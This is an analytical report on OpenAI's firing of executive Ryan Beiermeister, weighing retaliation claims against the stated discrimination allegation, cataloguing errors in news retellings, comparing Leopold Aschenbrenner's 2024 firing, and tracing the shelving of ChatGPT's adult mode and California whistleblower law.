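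Two smaller sites accused OpenAI in their headlines of firing Beiermeister for her objections. AIChief wrote that the company had "Axed" her "Over" her pushback, and Saha that it had fired her "for Opposing" adult mode. Neither article supports its headline. AIChief reports that the dismissal was said to stem from a discrimination allegation and quotes OpenAI's denial that her policy views played a part. Both headlines look like attempts to shorten a complicated story, but many people read only the headline.

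The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenAI so Desperate to Pump Erotica It Fired Staff Who Objected* asserts that the firing was retaliation. It calls the discrimination complaint "almost too perfectly on-script retaliation" and suggests that the company invented the conduct allegations. It contains no new evidence about the firing, so its argument rests on the order of events and on the blogger's low opinion of OpenAI and of Beiermeister's earlier employers.

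The order of events is weaker evidence than flyingpenguin's post implies. The post describes the leave of absence, the complaint and the firing as "a sequence, not a coincidence", but no outlet has reported whether the complaint came before or after the leave. Even if the post has the order right, one would expect the same order in an ordinary case, where a colleague complains and the company investigates and then fires someone.

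An innocent company would also have denied the link, so OpenAI's denial is weak evidence of one. The post still treats the denial as further evidence, on the grounds that it creates "plausible deniability" and warns other employees not to object.

The blogger could still be right, since companies sometimes use conduct complaints to get rid of critics and rarely leave proof that outsiders can find. The post offers a vivid account of what might have happened for readers already suspicious of OpenAI, but it has little to persuade undecided readers.

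### Whether the outlets should have mentioned the timing

News outlets had good reason to report Beiermeister's firing and her objections together. Both facts appear to be true, and the public had an interest in knowing that a senior executive doubted whether OpenAI could keep adult content away from teenagers. The company's statement that her departure was "not related to any issue she raised" would also make little sense to readers who didn't know what she had raised.

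Reporters who waited for proof before mentioning possible retaliation would miss most of the real cases. The company holds most of the documents, and the people who know what happened may be unable or unwilling to talk.

The objection is that placing two facts side by side suggests a link that the outlet never has to defend. Here the suggestion affects individuals as well as a company. Readers who decide that the complaint was false will also think badly of whoever made it, and that person cannot respond publicly without becoming identifiable. Headlines that present the alleged discrimination as fact do similar harm to Beiermeister, although she was able to deny it to the Journal.

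Readers also lacked the context they needed to judge the timing, and without it Beiermeister's opposition looks like defiance. Gizmodo, CNN, Newser, TechSpot and Townhall do not explain that objecting to risky features was a normal part of her job. Landymore describes what her team did but does not make that connection.

The outlets were right to mention the timing, but they should have added a sentence of context, such as "Beiermeister's job included reviewing planned features, and she has not said that OpenAI fired her for opposing this one." Newser and Gizmodo came closest to a fair account, despite Gizmodo's headline, because they gave the stated reason, her denial, her objections and OpenAI's response without claiming to know how these were connected. Townhall's word "suspect" is too strong because nobody has reported when she objected.

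### Errors in the retellings

News outlets also introduced errors as they repeated the story. Some errors make retaliation look more likely than the Journal's reporting does, while others favor OpenAI or are merely confusing.

News outlets differed on how openly Beiermeister objected to adult mode. According to Landymore and Babel, she told colleagues that she opposed it. TechSpot wrote that she "had spoken out against" it, and NewsBytes wrote that she had opposed it "publicly". The blogger at flyingpenguin went further and implied that she was a whistleblower. There is no sign that she criticized adult mode outside the company before OpenAI fired her. The difference matters because the people who decided to fire her would have known about a public protest but might not have heard about remarks to colleagues.

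Maverick-jkp made the most serious mistake, writing that Beiermeister filed the discrimination complaint herself and that OpenAI fired her shortly afterward, in February. The Journal reported that the allegation was against her and that OpenAI fired her in January. TechCrunch's headline may have caused the confusion, since "fired on discrimination claim" could mean a claim by her or against her. But Maverick-jkp's reference list also includes a headline that begins "An OpenAI Executive Was Fired for Sexual Discrimination", which makes clear that she was the one accused.

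The post includes other details that are not in the news reports. It describes a termination letter that cited performance and "cultural fit", and it quotes a company statement about "cultural alignment" that is nothing like the one Gizmodo printed. It also gives results from a survey of 342 AI policy professionals that is not among its three references. Maverick-jkp concludes that firing an executive right after she files a complaint creates "an appearance of retaliation". That would be reasonable if she had filed a complaint, but she had not, so a reader who trusted the post would think the case against OpenAI much stronger than it is.

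Another mistake was to name Altman as the person who fired Beiermeister. In *Founders Fund Assembles Tech Titans To Play Mafia*, a newsletter item about a filmed party game in which both appeared, Vendrell wrote that Altman "had previously fired" her after she criticized an erotic version of ChatGPT. The February reports attribute the decision to OpenAI and do not name the person who made it. Altman may have been involved, as chief executives often are when a vice president leaves, but that is a guess. Vendrell used the detail to set up a joke about revenge, but the error matters because Altman had announced adult mode himself and would have had a more personal reason than most managers to resent Beiermeister's criticism.

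LatestLY reported that OpenAI cited the discrimination claim as the "primary factor" in the firing "following an internal investigation". The reference to an investigation helps the company, but the other outlets do not mention one, and LatestLY gives no source for it beyond the company. OpenAI may well have investigated, since large employers usually do, but a single unsupported phrase in a rewritten article does not establish that it did.

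Saha misread OpenAI's statement as support for Beiermeister's denial that she had discriminated against anyone. The article quotes the denial, reports that a spokeswoman "supported" it, and then gives OpenAI's words about Beiermeister's valuable contributions. Those words were polite about her work but neither confirmed nor rejected her denial.

Townhall quoted Beiermeister's response as "entirely untrue", while the other outlets quoted it as "absolutely false". The meaning is the same, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on Townhall's exact wording, including its claim that she warned about adult mode "repeatedly".

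A few errors probably come from translation. The English version of dev.ua's article says Beiermeister returned from "vacation" shortly before the firing, and Babel calls her one of OpenAI's top "security" executives. Ukrainian uses the same word for leave and vacation, and the same word for safety and security. The "vacation" error could mislead readers about what happened, because employees nearly always choose to take a vacation, while an employer can impose a leave of absence during an inquiry.

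## Other departures and firings that shaped how the case was read

The Wall Street Journal's story about Beiermeister came out the same week that several other people left AI companies, some with public warnings. Many readers also remembered 2024, when a researcher OpenAI had fired accused the company of punishing him for raising a concern. Readers who knew of these events were likely to see her firing as another such case.

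### The week of February 9

Mrinank Sharma, who led an Anthropic team researching safeguards against AI misuse, left the company on Monday, February 9. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) prints his resignation letter in full. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not describe the pressures or criticize a particular decision. He wrote warmly about the company in much of the letter and said he hoped to study poetry next. Anthropic told CNN that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

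Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned the same week and explained why in a New York Times essay. OpenAI had just started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig worried that advertising revenue would later give the company strong reasons to override its own rules, which required ads to be clearly labeled and not to influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow those rules and did not object to advertising as such. The essay proposed alternatives, such as a surcharge on business customers to pay for free access, or an independent board with binding power over the use of people's conversations. It does not accuse OpenAI of punishing employees who disagreed with the company.

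On Wednesday, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other jobs. The company had set up the team in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, benefits everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and said the team's research was "wrapping up". OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganization and said the employees would do similar work, according to the news site Data Phoenix. The site also noted that OpenAI had dissolved another team concerned with its long-term mission, the superalignment team, in 2024.

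Two co-founders of xAI also left within 24 hours of each other that week. OpenAI had fired Beiermeister about five weeks earlier and had disbanded the mission alignment team "in recent weeks", but both events became part of the same week's news because reporters happened to publish them then.

### Where Beiermeister fits

CNN wrote of "a wave" of researchers and executives who were "loudly ringing the alarm bell on the way out". It cited Beiermeister's firing as an example of the tension between researchers worried about safety and executives eager for revenue, but added that high turnover is normal in Silicon Valley.

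Tech Brew's *One exit after another* was less cautious, summing up the week as "key people tasked with keeping AI safe" leaving over ethical concerns. It wrote that Beiermeister's firing "just happens to come right after" she opposed adult mode, which sarcastically suggests that her opposition led to the firing without asserting it. Like Townhall's similar wording, this depends on when she objected, which nobody has reported.

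Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* covered the same week but did not name Beiermeister. It was about insiders who had gone public with their fears, and she had not done so. Axios also reported that most people at the AI companies still expected to manage the technology without serious damage to society, a point that CNN and Tech Brew left out.

Axios's narrower grouping makes more sense. Hitzig and Sharma chose to leave and decided what to tell the public. OpenAI fired Beiermeister, and the public learned of her objections from anonymous sources. Her own statement concerned only the discrimination allegation. Her work also differed, because she was responsible for the rules of products people were already using, while Sharma's projects included defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and Achiam's team dealt with OpenAI's long-term mission. Hitzig's complaint is the closest to hers,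 since both women doubted that OpenAI's safeguards would hold up around a feature that could make money.

An employee's own account is also better evidence about a resignation than about a firing. Hitzig decided to leave, so her essay is good evidence of why she did. An employee who is fired may not know the real reason. If Beiermeister had published a long essay against adult mode, readers would know more about her opinions but hardly any more about why OpenAI fired her.

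### The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

A closer comparison is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024. He worked on the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control future AI systems much smarter than people. The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they were accused of leaking.

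Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or its most important technical secrets. He said he sent the memo to a couple of board members after a major security incident a few weeks later. According to him, the company's leaders were very unhappy about this, and human resources gave him an official warning.

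The leak allegation came later. According to Aschenbrenner, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI, his loyalty to the company and what he had done when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. The company then searched his files and found that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers. He said that sharing ideas like this was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed the sensitive material. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timeline he thought was already public.

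Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that it was "a firing and not a warning" because he had already been warned for sending the security memo to the board. He alleges a mixed motive, since he admits sharing the later document but says the company would have treated it as a minor matter if he had not angered its leaders earlier.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. The Times article, which The Star ran in Malaysia as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), supports part of his story. It reports that a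 hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about security after the breach.

So there is good evidence that he raised the concern, but only his word for what OpenAI told him when it fired him. The blogger Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the story looked bad for the company if it was true and complete, but noted that readers had heard only one side. Some former colleagues had found him difficult. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) quotes one who called him "a bit abrasive", and he admitted to Patel that he had not always been diplomatic. Managers may have tired of his manner, but that is hard to separate from his concerns if he was being abrasive about security.

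OpenAI might also say that it objected to his going over his managers' heads, not to his opinion about security. Patel found this defense unconvincing because the board was responsible for keeping the company to its mission and needed such information to do so.

Beiermeister's case broadly resembles this one. In both cases, an employee criticized something important, OpenAI fired them for an apparently separate reason, and the company denied that the criticism was a factor. Anyone who doubted that denial in 2024 would probably doubt the similar one in 2026.

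The two cases differ in their details. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the memo counted against him, but Beiermeister has not publicly described any such conversation. His alleged leak also resembled the memo incident, because both times he had passed on a document that managers did not want him to share. A discrimination complaint has no such link to a dispute about erotica. Such a complaint also involves a colleague, whereas a company can investigate a leak with little more than its own files. OpenAI would therefore have found it harder to invent the complaint against Beiermeister, although managers could still have exploited a real one.

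### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's firing, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the company shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

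Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision one of the few things that had "genuinely embarrassed" him as head of the company, and said he had not known about it. Within days, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents signed by Altman and other senior executives suggested he had known. His signature made his explanation harder to accept, though it does not prove that he read every clause.

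On May 23, OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the agreement bound both sides, and said it would drop the language from its exit paperwork. If OpenAI kept to this, Beiermeister did not have to choose in 2026 between her vested shares and her freedom to criticize the company. She could still have accepted a confidential settlement, but it is not known whether OpenAI offered one.

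On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did not go far enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

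- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts;
- support open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to the group but said it offered few specifics. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying New York Times story was that Microsoft might have released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the agreements employees had to sign to work at OpenAI might explain why the group revealed so little.

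Jacob Hilton, another signatory, credited OpenAI for changing the agreements but wrote that employees "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as firings and lawsuits (The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*). In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized staff for taking concerns to federal authorities (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*).

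OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024, and that October it released a policy telling employees they should feel free to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal" (OpenAI, 2024). It published a revised version on January 12, 2026, within days of firing Beiermeister. The revised *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) lists retaliation as a form of misconduct that staff can report, and has a separate category for AI safety concerns. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive policy of its kind among the leading AI companies.

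The closeness of the two dates is probably a coincidence. AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI detailed suggestions, so the revision had separate origins. OpenAI's written rules for protecting critics were better by early 2026 than when it fired Aschenbrenner. It is not known whether Beiermeister ever used the policy's channels.

### How much the record should count

Readers could fit Beiermeister's firing into a familiar story, which Platformer had described in 2024 with Meta and Google as earlier examples. In that story, a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, and breaks up their team when they speak out.

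If OpenAI had fired critics for their criticism before, it would be more likely to have done so again. But most of the events that readers had in mind were not cases of OpenAI firing a critic. Sharma worked for a different company, Hitzig resigned, and the members of the mission alignment team got other jobs at OpenAI. The exit agreements are more relevant, because they show that OpenAI was willing to use money to discourage criticism, though they applied to people who were already leaving, and the company withdrew them under pressure. Among the OpenAI cases known by February 2026, Aschenbrenner's most resembles a retaliatory firing.

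A rough calculation shows how much one such case should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that a firing like Beiermeister's was retaliation, held about as firmly as if they had seen ten firings, one of them retaliatory. Aschenbrenner's firing is the eleventh. If they are certain that OpenAI retaliated against him, their estimate rises to 2 in 11, or 18%. If they think there is a 50% chance that it did, they should count his case as half a retaliatory firing, and their estimate rises to 1.5 in 11, or about 14%.

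If Beiermeister's opposition to adult mode multiplies the odds of retaliation by about 3.3, as assumed earlier, the probability is about 34% counting Aschenbrenner as half a case and a little over 40% counting him as a full case, compared with 27% without him. The record raises the probability noticeably, but retaliation is still less likely than not on these assumptions. The increase should be larger for a reader whose initial 10% was little more than a guess.

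The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 also allege retaliation. Because the company dismissed them together, for later readers this adds something closer to one disputed case than three.

These figures are probably too high, because the cases people hear about are not a fair sample. Aschenbrenner's firing became famous partly because he had raised a concern and was willing to discuss it on a podcast. Companies also fire people for ordinary misconduct, and those cases rarely make the news. A proper estimate would compare how often OpenAI fires employees who have objected to its plans with how often it fires similar employees who have not, but nobody outside the company has those numbers.

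Departures of safety staff also need to be compared with departures of other staff and with safety hires. In early February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro left a safety job at Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, which does not fit the view that safety experts were fleeing OpenAI. In the summer, Achiam and OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems left, but so did its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the changes mainly to strategy as the company prepared to go public.

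Repetition can also make a pattern look stronger than it is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, discusses the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. This can happen to true claims as well as false ones. Lichtenberg counted at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements at leading AI companies since 2023, but did not include Beiermeister's firing.

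CNN and Tech Brew did include her in their lists, which creates a risk of circular reasoning. A reader who sees her name there may conclude that OpenAI pushes out its critics, then use that conclusion to decide why it fired her. A reader can avoid this by setting her case aside first. The remaining OpenAI examples that February were one disputed firing from 2024, a resignation over advertising and a team whose members still had jobs.

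## What became of adult mode and of Beiermeister, March to December 2026

OpenAI was still planning to release adult mode when the public learned of Beiermeister's firing in February 2026. In mid-March, the Wall Street Journal revealed how strongly OpenAI's outside advisers had opposed the plan and how often age prediction had mistaken minors for adults. OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely about six weeks after the firing became public.

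### The well-being council's warning

OpenAI briefed the well-being council on adult mode in January, the same month it fired Beiermeister. The members objected unanimously, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes the Journal's article. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get around the protections. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

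Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that the Journal's sources described the council's members as "unanimous—and furious". OpenAI had told them it would go ahead despite their concerns, which it was entitled to do because the council could only advise. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* claims that the council's response "blindsided executives", but that seems unlikely if the company had already decided to override the concerns.

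Beiermeister and the council both doubted that OpenAI could keep teenagers out. The council's worry about emotional dependence applied to adults too, so even perfect age checks would not have resolved it. That worry was an expert judgment about a product that had no users yet, rather than a research finding.

OpenAI employees had also warned that adult mode could lead to compulsive use, push users toward increasingly extreme content, and displace real relationships. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, a company spokeswoman told the Journal that ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world. That addresses only the concern about relationships.

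The council's warning slightly strengthens the case that OpenAI retaliated against Beiermeister. OpenAI was prepared to override a unanimous council, so it was probably less open to objections than its official position suggested. The company officially shared her concern about minors and had delayed the launch to improve age prediction, which was a reason to doubt retaliation. The outlets do not give the day of the briefing, so it is unclear whether she still worked at OpenAI at the time.

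### How many minors could have got through

The Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. Engadget wrote that the error rate "would have translated to millions of minors accessing erotic chats".

Twelve million is better treated as a rough upper figure for the number who would have seen erotic chats in a given week, for four reasons:

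- The 12% rate applied "at one point", and OpenAI was still trying to improve the system.
- Some of the 100 million had presumably given their real age when they signed up. ChatGPT puts those users in the teen version automatically, so the 12% may not apply to them.
- Many teenagers would not have asked for erotica. If one in ten of the misclassified users did so in a given week, the figure would be 1.2 million.
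- Adult mode might have required separate proof of age. Business Today (2026) reports that users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* mentions planned age verification in ChatGPT's app code.

Proof of age would make the biggest difference, because a 15-year-old the system mistook for an adult would still have to pass an ID or selfie check. But it is unclear whether OpenAI would have required proof from everyone.

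The number of minors reached could also be higher than 12 million, because some teenagers would have used a parent's account or borrowed an ID, and the total over a year could exceed that of any one week. Even if only 1% of the 12 million had seen erotic chats, that would be 120,000 minors a week.

Later reports gave an error rate of "over 10%", which may be a different measurement. The 12% is the share of minors the system mistook for adults. The Next Web describes its figure of about 10% as the share of all users the system could misclassify, which would include adults mistaken for minors.

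The two figures are compatible. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). If the system was wrong about 10% of them, it misclassified 90 million people. Of those, 12 million were minors classified as adults, so the other 78 million were adults classified as minors, or roughly 10% of all adult users. OpenAI could have caught more minors by having the system classify users as minors on weaker evidence, but it would then have wrongly restricted even more adults.

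OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Even if both claims are true, the system may not have been good enough for adult mode, because an error rate that is acceptable for hiding diet tips from teenagers may be too high for keeping them out of sexual conversations.

### From a delay to an indefinite hold

OpenAI had postponed adult mode again before the Journal's March article. At the start of the month, a spokesperson told the journalist Alex Heath that the company wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now", such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reports that OpenAI still wanted to release the feature but no longer gave a date. According to Futurism, the company added that "getting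 the experience right will take more time".

The Decoder reports that OpenAI also acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems as reasons for the delay. But in mid-March Tangermann, citing the Journal, wrote that OpenAI was aiming to release adult mode in about a month.

On March 26, OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that it had put the project on hold indefinitely. It wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release the feature. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson said the company had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

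OpenAI's public position did not rule out reviving adult mode, so several headlines describing it as dropped or buried were a little too strong. The Financial Times' sources did say that the company had internally discussed scrapping the project entirely.

OpenAI had not revived adult mode by early September. A column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. It is unclear whether OpenAI's plans changed between then and December, though a launch would probably have attracted wide coverage.

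Meanwhile, OpenAI began rolling out a stricter teen mode on August 18 and planned to try to enroll all young users automatically, according to *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026). Automatic enrollment can only work for teenagers whom OpenAI correctly identifies, so errors in age prediction still mattered without adult mode.

In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The finding somewhat supports the view that OpenAI's protections for minors were still inadequate nine months after it fired Beiermeister. But the group tested a product designed for teenagers, so its verdict is only indirect evidence of how well OpenAI would have kept them out of adult mode.

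### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it dropped its plans for an adult chatbot because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and because it wanted to concentrate on core products such as coding assistants rather than "side quests", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The newspaper's sources described several other problems.

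One was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and engineers found it harder than expected to make them produce it reliably. The Next Web reports that when engineers used datasets containing sexual content, the models also generated scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. According to The Decoder's account of the Journal article, the company also struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenarios and child sexual abuse material.

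Employees questioned whether an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" compared with the risk to the company's reputation. Altman had reportedly suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so these investors seem to have disagreed with him about the business case as well as the risks.

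Investors also had the recent example of xAI's Grok. It had generated child sexual abuse material, and users could still make sexualized images of people without their consent after xAI issued a fix, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Adult mode would have been limited to text, so it could not have produced such images. But OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI had just listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors.

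It is unclear which reason mattered most. heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and internal resistance were decisive. Gus Hurwitz, an academic at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would view the move first as "simply a pure business decision". He compared it to OpenAI's closure of its video app, Sora, in the same week. OpenAI had also scaled back a shopping feature and was preparing for a possible stock market listing.

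Hurwitz's comparison is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI shelved adult mode solely because of the safety objections. The company was cutting back on other consumer products with quite different problems, so it might have shelved adult mode even if the advisers and employees had been happy with it.

However, OpenAI's explanation changed during March. At the start of the month, its spokesperson mainly talked about priorities. By the end, the company also said it needed to study emotional attachment, one of the council's main concerns. This is modest evidence that the objections had an effect, although a company retreating for financial reasons might also prefer to talk about research.

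The business and safety explanations also overlap. Investors feared for OpenAI's reputation because they thought adult mode might harm people, or appear to. The feature would have been less of a financial risk if age prediction had been nearly perfect and the models had reliably refused illegal material.

### Whether events proved Beiermeister right

The March reports support both concerns that the Journal's sources attributed to Beiermeister. She reportedly doubted that OpenAI could keep adult material away from teenagers, and its age-prediction system had at one point let through about one minor in eight. She also reportedly thought the company's protections against child-exploitation content were too weak, and it was still having trouble blocking such content in erotic stories two months after she left.

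This evidence supports her position better than the shelving does, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to shelve adult mode anyway. But it does not prove that she was right to oppose the feature altogether. Someone could agree that all the reported problems were real and still think OpenAI should fix them and then launch, which was roughly the company's position until late March.

The shelving of adult mode is almost no help in working out why OpenAI fired Beiermeister. The company would have faced the same investors, lawsuits and technical problems in March whether it had fired her for discrimination or for criticizing adult mode, so it was about equally likely to shelve the feature in either case.

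OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode in March does not show that it had agreed with Beiermeister all along. The people who fired her in early January did not know the company would drop the feature, and at the time it was telling the council that it intended to go ahead.

### What happened to the other critics

Opposition to adult mode was widespread. Retaliation looks less likely if OpenAI tolerated the other critics, but managers facing growing opposition also had more reason to remove a vice president who might lead it, or to fire her to discourage others.

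There is little information about what happened to the other critics. The Financial Times quoted an unnamed former senior employee who said, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections." According to Business Today, this person said the issue had contributed to their departure, while Engadget and heise reported that the person left over adult mode.

The coverage does not suggest that the former employee was Beiermeister. Engadget calls the person "he", and the outlets seem to describe someone who chose to leave. If that is right, at least one other senior critic left OpenAI without being fired. This evidence against a general policy of firing critics is weak, because people sometimes resign when they expect to lose their jobs, and the outlets do not report how managers treated this person.

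The March articles do not mention OpenAI firing anyone for opposing adult mode, but they could easily have left cases out. The accounts in Business Today, The Next Web, heise and Newser do not mention Beiermeister's firing, the best-known case, although the Journal had reported it only weeks earlier.

The members of the well-being council objected more forcefully than Beiermeister is known to have. It is unclear whether they all stayed on. Even if they did, OpenAI could have kept them for other reasons, since dismissing a whole panel of mental health experts would have drawn a lot of attention.

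### The "Mafia" show and the move to Founders Fund

Beiermeister was next in the news in June for appearing on the game show *MAFIA the GAME*, a filmed version of a party game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly in the mafia. Konduparty (2026) reports that the show debuted on YouTube and X in early June, with Altman among the players. The Journal and a technology newsletter both noted that Beiermeister was playing against the head of the company that had fired her.

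The show came from Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. *Founders Fund's New Media Play* (Dotan, 2026) credits the idea to Mike Solana, the firm's chief marketing officer. The players included one current and one former partner, friends of Solana, and founders of companies the firm has invested in, including OpenAI. Altman and Beiermeister could each have accepted an invitation for reasons unrelated to the other.

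Dotan wrote on June 4 that Founders Fund had filmed the show "a few months back", which was probably after the firing in January. If so, Altman and Beiermeister were willing to play a game together on camera after she was fired, which is slight evidence against an open feud between them. It does not show that she accepted OpenAI's reason for firing her, or that Altman had any part in the decision.

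In July, Beiermeister joined Founders Fund, which lists her as a partner. She invests in young companies working on AI infrastructure, defense, energy and biotechnology, according to her Slush profile.

Her new job is weak evidence in her favor. A firm hiring a partner would normally ask why she left her last job, and an investor in OpenAI might find out more than the public could. Founders Fund evidently did not consider the allegation disqualifying, but it may have heard only her side or cared more about her experience. It may also have known her already, since Peter Thiel, one of its partners, co-founded Palantir, where she used to work.

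The job also gives her a possible reason to stay quiet, because a public fight with OpenAI could embarrass her employer, which owns part of OpenAI. This can explain why she said so little between February and July only if she was already hoping to work there.

Neither side appears to have said much more about the firing by December 2026. The Journal's June article about the show only repeated the stated reason. OpenAI's published comments on shelving adult mode did not mention Beiermeister, and she does not seem to have publicly claimed that the decision proved her right.

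## What a retaliation claim would have to show in California

Beiermeister does not appear to have sued OpenAI or complained to a government agency about the firing, though a private arbitration or settlement could have gone unnoticed. She may still file a claim. Workers generally have one year to file a retaliation complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, so her deadline would fall in early January 2027. Lawsuits generally have longer deadlines.

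Applying the law to her case is therefore only an illustration. It assumes California law governs her employment, which is likely because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, although the news reports do not give her work location.

California employers can generally fire people for any reason that a law or contract does not forbid, and disagreeing with the chief executive about a product has no special protection. Beiermeister could prove that OpenAI fired her for opposing adult mode and still lose in court if all she had opposed was a lawful feature.

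### What she would have had to report, and to whom

California's main whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (full text on FindLaw), forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for a protected disclosure. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They must also give it to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

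The protection applies even if reporting such problems is part of the employee's job, so Beiermeister would not lose it just because her job included raising objections.

An employee can also be protected for reporting something the employer already knows. The California Supreme Court decided this in 2023, in a case the Labor Commissioner brought against the business Kolla's, whose owner had fired a worker and made threats about her immigration status. According to the court's opinion, the trial court had rejected the whistleblower claim because the worker complained to her employer instead of an agency, but the Supreme Court sided with the commissioner. So OpenAI could not defeat a claim by Beiermeister just by showing that management already knew about the flaws in age prediction.

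The news reports say only that Beiermeister told "colleagues" about her objections. Telling Altman or the head of child safety would probably meet the requirement, but complaining to a friend on another team probably would not. As a vice president, she very likely raised her concerns with someone senior, though nobody has reported that she did.

What she told them matters even more. Her reported concern about child-exploitation content comes closest to a protected disclosure, because sexual images of real children are illegal and federal law requires online services to report those they find. If she had told a manager, "Our filters caught forty of these images last week and we reported none of them," that would almost certainly be protected. Saying only that the filters should be better probably would not be, because a company's safeguards can be weaker than its own experts want without breaking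 any law.

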